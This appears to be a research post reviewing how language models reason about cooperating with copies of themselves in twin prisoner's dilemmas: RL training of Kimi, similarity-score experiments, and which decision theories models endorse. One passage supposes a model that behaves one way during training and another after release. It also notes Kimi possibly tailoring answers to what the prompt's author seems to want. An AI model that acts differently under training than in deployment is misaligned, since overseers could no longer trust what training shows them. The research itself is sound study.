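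Another option is to change how the model reasons and leave the algorithm alone. If Kimi always chose the policy it would want every instance to follow, it would always hold at the standard fair, and training would have no slashes to reinforce. The note gives a case where this fails. If the payoff for defecting alone is raised to 4, the best shared policy is to hold only 75% of the time. Some answers then slash and score higher, so p drifts down. A random number tool would help, because a model that always follows the number produces no examples of deviation for training to reinforce. But once an answer slashes when its number means hold, that answer scores above average, and training makes deviation more likely.

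### Which theory the training supports

The standard algorithm compares two cards while keeping p fixed, as a causal theorist would. This doesn't show that the causal theorist is right about which choice is rational, because the algorithm's designers chose what to keep fixed. A developer could have taught the same model to hold by using a different reward, which only requires adding two numbers together.

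The trained behaviour also does not distinguish causal theory from evidential theory, since an evidential theorist who knows p also slashes. PPO is another common algorithm, and two commenters agreed about which actions it produces but disagreed about which kind of agent it creates. One said that it creates causal agents. The other said that it creates evidential agents, but that the reward takes p into account, so a tickle defence applies and they act as causal agents would.

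The two theories do differ if whoever gives the reward is unsure of p. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, considers an overseer who assigns rewards according to beliefs about the world instead of the true outcome. Suppose an overseer at the fair sees one card and thinks that p is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. The expected profit is then 0.64 for a HOLD card and 0.36 for a SLASH card, as it was for an instance with this prior. An overseer who uses these expectations as rewards trains the model to hold. After seeing a few thousand cards, the same overseer would know p well and start to reward slashing.

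Kimi's new opinions are weak evidence about the theories for a similar reason. Training changed them by rewarding a choice of card, without giving Kimi any new argument. Its earlier opinions presumably came from the texts and training it had already received, so they are no more independent.

Even a model that slashes throughout its training might not reason causally elsewhere. The commenter on Redwood Research's blog imagines a model that follows functional theory and believes its actions are no evidence about its environment during training but will be after release. Such a model could defect for 70 steps without changing its decision theory. Kimi's answers to the abstract questions suggest that it did not separate its behavior in training from its decision theory as cleanly as this.

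## How current models reason about their copies

Kimi K2.6 learned to slash by playing against itself. Researchers have also given models with no extra training a dilemma and some information about how similar the other player is. Most of these models cooperate if the other player is similar enough. In the published examples of their reasoning, they usually cooperate because they expect both players to give the same answer, and they barely consider that each answer is sampled separately.

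### When the prompt doesn't mention similarity

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that recent models consistently defect in single-shot social dilemmas, with or without written reasoning. So if a model starts to cooperate when the prompt describes the other player as similar, that information is the likely reason.

Repeated games are harder to interpret because a model that cooperates with its copy at the end of a long game may cooperate with anybody. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models played against an opponent that the prompt called only "another player". In ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. In the final round, when the opponent could no longer retaliate, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro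 stopped cooperating completely.

### Graded similarity scores

Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a single prisoner's dilemma with 1 added to the standard payoffs, so joint cooperation earned 2 points and joint defection earned 1. Each model stated a probability for each action, and a program then drew the action. In the prompt, the researchers gave the similarity of the two agents' decision-making as a percentage, defined as how similarly the agents reason and reach conclusions when they face the same strategic problem. They also wrote that each agent was trying to maximise its own points and that both could see the similarity score.

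The similarity scores ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, with ten samples at each step. Of two further prompts, one omitted similarity and one described the score as existing but unavailable.

| Model | No mention of similarity | As the score rises |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | defects | switches sharply to full cooperation |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | defects | moves gradually to full cooperation |
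| Qwen 3.5 27B | defects | moves to full cooperation |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | defects | cooperates 70% of the time at a score of 80%, then falls to 0% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | defects | always defects |
| GPT-4o | mixes both actions | keeps mixing, with slowly rising cooperation |

The six models in the first three rows always defected at a score of 0% and reached full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80%. Kundu and colleagues chose models partly to limit costs, so several are the smaller models in their families.

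Payoffs affected these choices much as an expected-value calculation would predict. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 made no real difference. In the games where cooperating gave the other player more for the same sacrifice, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated once the score reached a point between 10% and 30%. The calculated thresholds for those games are 20% and 10%. With its reasoning effort set to high, Gemini defected below a score of 50% in the original game and cooperated above it, matching the calculated threshold exactly.

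Other results fit the calculation less well. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when told only that a score existed. When the prompt gave the players' difference instead of their similarity, Gemma cooperated only at 0% different, and Claude Haiku always defected, although "30% different" was intended to mean the same as "70% similar".

Cooperation also fell in the three-player public goods game. Gemini contributed at high rates at scores of 60% and above, but DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Claude Haiku never contributed at all. Kundu and colleagues point out that if each of the other two players has a 50% chance of contributing, both contribute only 25% of the time. But a contributor gains from each of them separately, so the threshold is still 50%.

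The models didn't seem to cooperate out of concern for the other player. A separate model checked each chain of thought for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was an important consideration for every model, and concern for the players' combined payoff was mostly absent. The argument that players in the same position would probably decide alike became more common as the scores rose, appearing in up to 96% of the chains. This resembles the situation at the fair, where each instance cares only about its own stall.

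### What the models take a score to mean

A model that uses the score in a calculation also has to assume what the other player does when it doesn't match. Most often, the models assumed that it would then defect, as ordinary game theory recommends. In a few examples they assumed that it would do the opposite of whatever they did. The two assumptions give different advice:

| If the other player doesn't match, it | Score | Cooperating is worth | Defecting is worth | Cooperate above |
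|---|---|---|---|---|
| defects | 60% | 1.2 | 1.0 | 50% |
| defects | 80% | 1.6 | 1.0 | 50% |
| does the opposite | 60% | 1.2 | 1.8 | 75% |
| does the opposite | 80% | 1.6 | 1.4 | 75% |

The score works like the correlation ρ in the first two rows and is the probability that the actions match in the last two. If both actions are equally likely beforehand, a 75% chance of a match corresponds to a ρ of 0.5, so both thresholds require equally strong evidence. One model may therefore switch at 60% and another at 80% only because they interpret the percentage differently, even if they apply the same decision theory.

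The assumption of opposite actions also appeared in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and the worst outcome is that neither swerves. When Gemma was told that the other driver was 0% similar, it always drove straight. Its stated reason was that a completely different driver would not choose the same action. But unrelated decisions aren't necessarily opposite, so two drivers with nothing in common could easily both drive straight and crash.

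Not every model cooperated, even at 100% similarity. GPT 5.4 mini reasoned that defection is dominant and that the other player, reasoning the same way, would defect too. It considered similarity only after settling on defection, to predict the other player's move. An evidential decision theorist would also ask what the other player would do if the model cooperated.

At a score of 80%, one Claude Haiku sample calculated an expected payoff of 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting, and cooperated. At 100%, another concluded that two identical reasoners would both recognise that defecting is dominant and defect. A percentage below 100 may lead the model to calculate expected payoffs, and "100%" may lead it to argue from the fact that the reasoners are identical. This would explain why cooperation fell at the highest scores. But the drop disappeared when the prompt named a benchmark as the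 source of the score, and Claude Haiku's cooperation rose steadily with the score.

At a score of 50%, two Kimi samples calculated that cooperating and defecting were worth the same. One cooperated because this made joint cooperation possible, while the other defected because defection has the better worst case and is safer if the score is slightly wrong.

### Scores with no evidence behind them

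Kundu and colleagues tested whether models check that a similarity score is real evidence about the other player's choice. They told the models that the score came from one of ten sources, including moral dilemmas, a personality test, expert-level academic questions and earlier answers to the same prisoner's dilemma. For the two random sources, an outside process tossed coins or rolled dice for each agent, and the score was the share of results that matched.

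The source of the scores made little difference. Gemini and Claude Haiku responded to random scores much as they did to the others. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated the random scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the random score was 100%.

These models don't seem to estimate how strongly the two choices are linked, which evidential decision theory requires them to do. This is partly due to the prompt, which instructed them to think hard about how relevant the source was but also stated that the other agent's decision-making was, for example, 80% similar to theirs. A model that accepted this figure was following its instructions, even if the coin tosses couldn't support it.

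Models also overestimate similarity when they judge it themselves. Kundu and colleagues showed each model another model's answers and reasoning on a benchmark and asked it to rate how similar the two models were. On the academic questions, these ratings were much higher than the actual rate of matching answers. The models then played each other in a game where joint defection yields a payoff of 1 and joint cooperation yields 2. The average payoff was 1.02 when the similarity scores were based on actual agreement and 1.62 when they were the models' own ratings.

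The inflated ratings therefore made the players better off on average. They don't show that the players' choices were linked, because two players who both wrongly expect a match can both cooperate and earn 2. A player like GPT 5.4 mini, which defects at every score, can exploit the same mistake.

### Whether the other player has to be a copy

A model might cooperate with its copy because it recognises the copy as itself, or because it expects the copy to choose as it does. Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026), in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, tried to separate these explanations in a study of seven models and more than 200,000 decisions. Models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy, so the apparent effect of self-recognition came from the expected correlation.

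This is what evidential theory recommends, since it gives no special weight to identity. It also fits Ballestero and colleagues' naming games, where telling a model that it faced an identical copy had little effect on the outcomes. Kundu and colleagues mention an experiment by Long and Teplica (2025) in which naming the other player as the model's own kind did change contributions to a repeated public goods game. But a model's name can also suggest how the other player will behave, so this result doesn't conflict with Za and colleagues' explanation.

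In other experiments, the models had to work out the similarity for themselves. *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents that plan optimally in simple social dilemmas consistently settle into stable cooperation. Kundu and colleagues say the agents could see either the full history of their games together or how each had played against the same third parties.

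Meulemans and colleagues explain the result with an *embedded Bayesian agent*, which is uncertain about its own decision-making and predicts its own future actions as it predicts everything else. If it has inferred that its partner behaves similarly, its own decision to cooperate is evidence that the partner will cooperate too. An instance that doesn't know p, the model's probability, reasons the same way, except that the embedded agent must also find out whether the other player shares p.

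Past play can strengthen the link between twins' choices by showing that the other player is a twin, but it can also weaken the evidence from one more action by showing what twins usually do in this game. Suppose an instance has a uniform prior over p. If it learns from unrelated games that its neighbour is certainly a twin, ρ is still 1/3. If it learns this from ten rounds at the fair in which both twins faced the same prompt every time, it has also seen 20 draws from the shared distribution, and ρ falls to 1/23. An embedded agent should therefore find past play in other games more favourable to cooperation than a long record of the same game.

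An earlier theoretical paper, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), distinguishes two kinds of stable outcome. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent does what is best given its own beliefs about how its choices correlate with others'. An *embedded equilibrium* takes the true similarities between the agents into account. Models that cooperate because of a meaningless score could be in a subjective embedded equilibrium but not an embedded one. Playing the game may not correct their beliefs, because as long as both cooperate, neither sees what would have happened if it had defected.

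### "Same weights, same sheet"

The sheet in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes the other vendor as another instance of the model, with the same weights and reading the same sheet, but gives no score. The shared weights and sheet imply that both instances have the same probability p of choosing a given card, but don't guarantee that the two cards will match.

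The chain of thought that begins with the dominance argument and ends in HOLD comes from the first training step. In it, Kimi treats two samples from the same distribution as certain to match. At one point it allows that the other instance might be persuaded by the dominance argument and slash, "just as I might", which is a fair description of sampling. Later it notes that the outputs are "generated independently but from identical inputs", but then reasons that the model is deterministic, so the outputs will be the same and it is in effect choosing for both stalls. It dismisses different random seeds because the sheet's wording "strongly implies identical output".

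In a sample from halfway through training, Kimi reasons the same way. It writes that the two outputs will be identical, or at least drawn from the same distribution, then questions whether this is true and concludes that the sheet implies perfect correlation.

Which of these two descriptions is used can change the decision. An evidential theorist holds if the cards must match, but slashes if they are separate draws and her prior over p is uniform. Kimi's conclusion could still be right for an instance that believes the model almost always gives the same answer to this sheet, but the chain of thought contains no estimate of how often it does.

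In the earlier chain, Kimi also observes that many puzzles of this kind are written to elicit cooperation between copies. It may therefore be holding partly because it guesses that the prompt's author wants cooperation. Two transcripts can't show how common either pattern is, and the reasons given in a chain of thought don't always determine the answer.

### Which theories the models endorse

The note on Kimi reports that when Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol stated their views on decision theory directly, each chose functional decision theory (FDT) in 100 of 100 samples. Claude Fable 5 often added that it favoured this family of theories more generally, including updateless theory.

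The benchmark by Oesterheld and colleagues is more detailed and has two kinds of multiple-choice questions. Capability questions have a correct answer. In one, Alice is about to face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, and the model must say whether she should buy a sleep mask to avoid seeing what is in them. Attitude questions ask what the model would recommend, for example when two exact copies play a prisoner's dilemma and the second chooses without seeing the first one's choice.

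Oesterheld and colleagues found that more capable models tended to favour evidential theory. According to Kundu and colleagues, Anthropic found the same trend in its 2026 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7. Before it was trained on twin dilemmas, Kimi gave answers consistent only with evidential theory on just over half of the 130 attitude questions.

This is consistent with the models' preference for FDT, which usually agrees with evidential theory about copies and predictors. An exception is the case of sampled twins with a known p, where evidential and causal theorists both slash, but an FDT agent that treats p as its function's output holds. An attitude question about this case would help show whether a model follows FDT or evidential theory.

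### Whether a stated theory predicts play

Knowing that a model prefers FDT isn't enough to predict what it will do at the fair, because FDT's advice there depends on what the instance thinks its decision determines. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore endorse FDT in every sample and still post different cards.

There is limited evidence on whether a model's views on decision theory are related to how it plays. Training that changed Kimi's play also changed its stated views, so the two are connected. But Kimi's initial cooperation rates differed from prompt to prompt, and a general opinion about decision theory can't explain those differences because it stays the same across prompts.

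GPT-5.6 Sol endorses functional decision theory and GPT 5.4 mini defects even at 100% similarity, but comparing them doesn't help much either, because one model's behaviour is a poor guide to that of another from the same developer. Affonso found that cooperation in repeated games fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano.

Models' stated views may also depend on things other than the arguments. When the untrained Kimi chose causal theory despite reading that most LessWrong users take one box, its reasoning included a hostile remark about the forum just over half the time. Kimi's opinion of the forum's users thus seems to have affected its opinion of their view, or at least how it defended its answer.

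A few observed choices may be a better guide to a model's behavior. Za and colleagues used 5 to 10 test scenarios to predict how a model would behave in new ones, and their method explained about half of the variation on average. Researchers could test whether adding each model's answers to the attitude questions improves the predictions. They would need answers and game choices from the same models, including choices in games where the theories recommend different actions.

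### A test with independent draws

None of these studies compares prompts that differ only in whether they state that the twins' draws are independent, and none gives a model its measured p. Four of Kimi's training prompts come close to stating independence, since they include the fact that the two choices need not match, but they also differ from the other prompts in their stories and payoffs. Kundu and colleagues tell models that a program will draw the final actions from the stated probabilities, but not whether the draws are independent.

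Their games also couldn't show whether a model had taken independence into account. In all five, the best policy for exact copies is to take the same action every time, so a model that assumes identical outputs gives the same answer as one that chooses a single probability for both players.

A prisoner's dilemma in which defecting alone pays 10 would distinguish between them. Researchers could keep the format in which each instance states a percentage for holding and a program draws the card. In one version of the prompt, they would tell the instances that both runs use the same random draws, and in the other, that all their draws are independent.

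| How the instance reasons | States with shared draws | States with independent draws |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 0% | 0% |
| Assumes identical cards in any case | 100% | 100% |
| Chooses one percentage for both | 100% | 56% |

An evidential theorist who is sure the twin will state the same percentage, whatever it is, gives the answers in the last row. Adding a long record of the percentages that earlier instances stated would distinguish this theorist from one who chooses a policy for both twins. If nearly all the recorded percentages were 56%, the evidential theorist would switch to 0% with independent draws, while the policy chooser would stay at 56%.

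The researchers would have to vary the wording, since replacing "similar" with "different" stopped some models from cooperating. They should also check that the models understand what independent draws imply. For example, they could tell an instance that it and its twin each hold with probability 0.7, and ask how often their cards will match. The correct answer is 58%. An instance that answers 100% has confused having the same distribution with having the same card, so its decision to hold would be weak evidence about which decision theory it follows.
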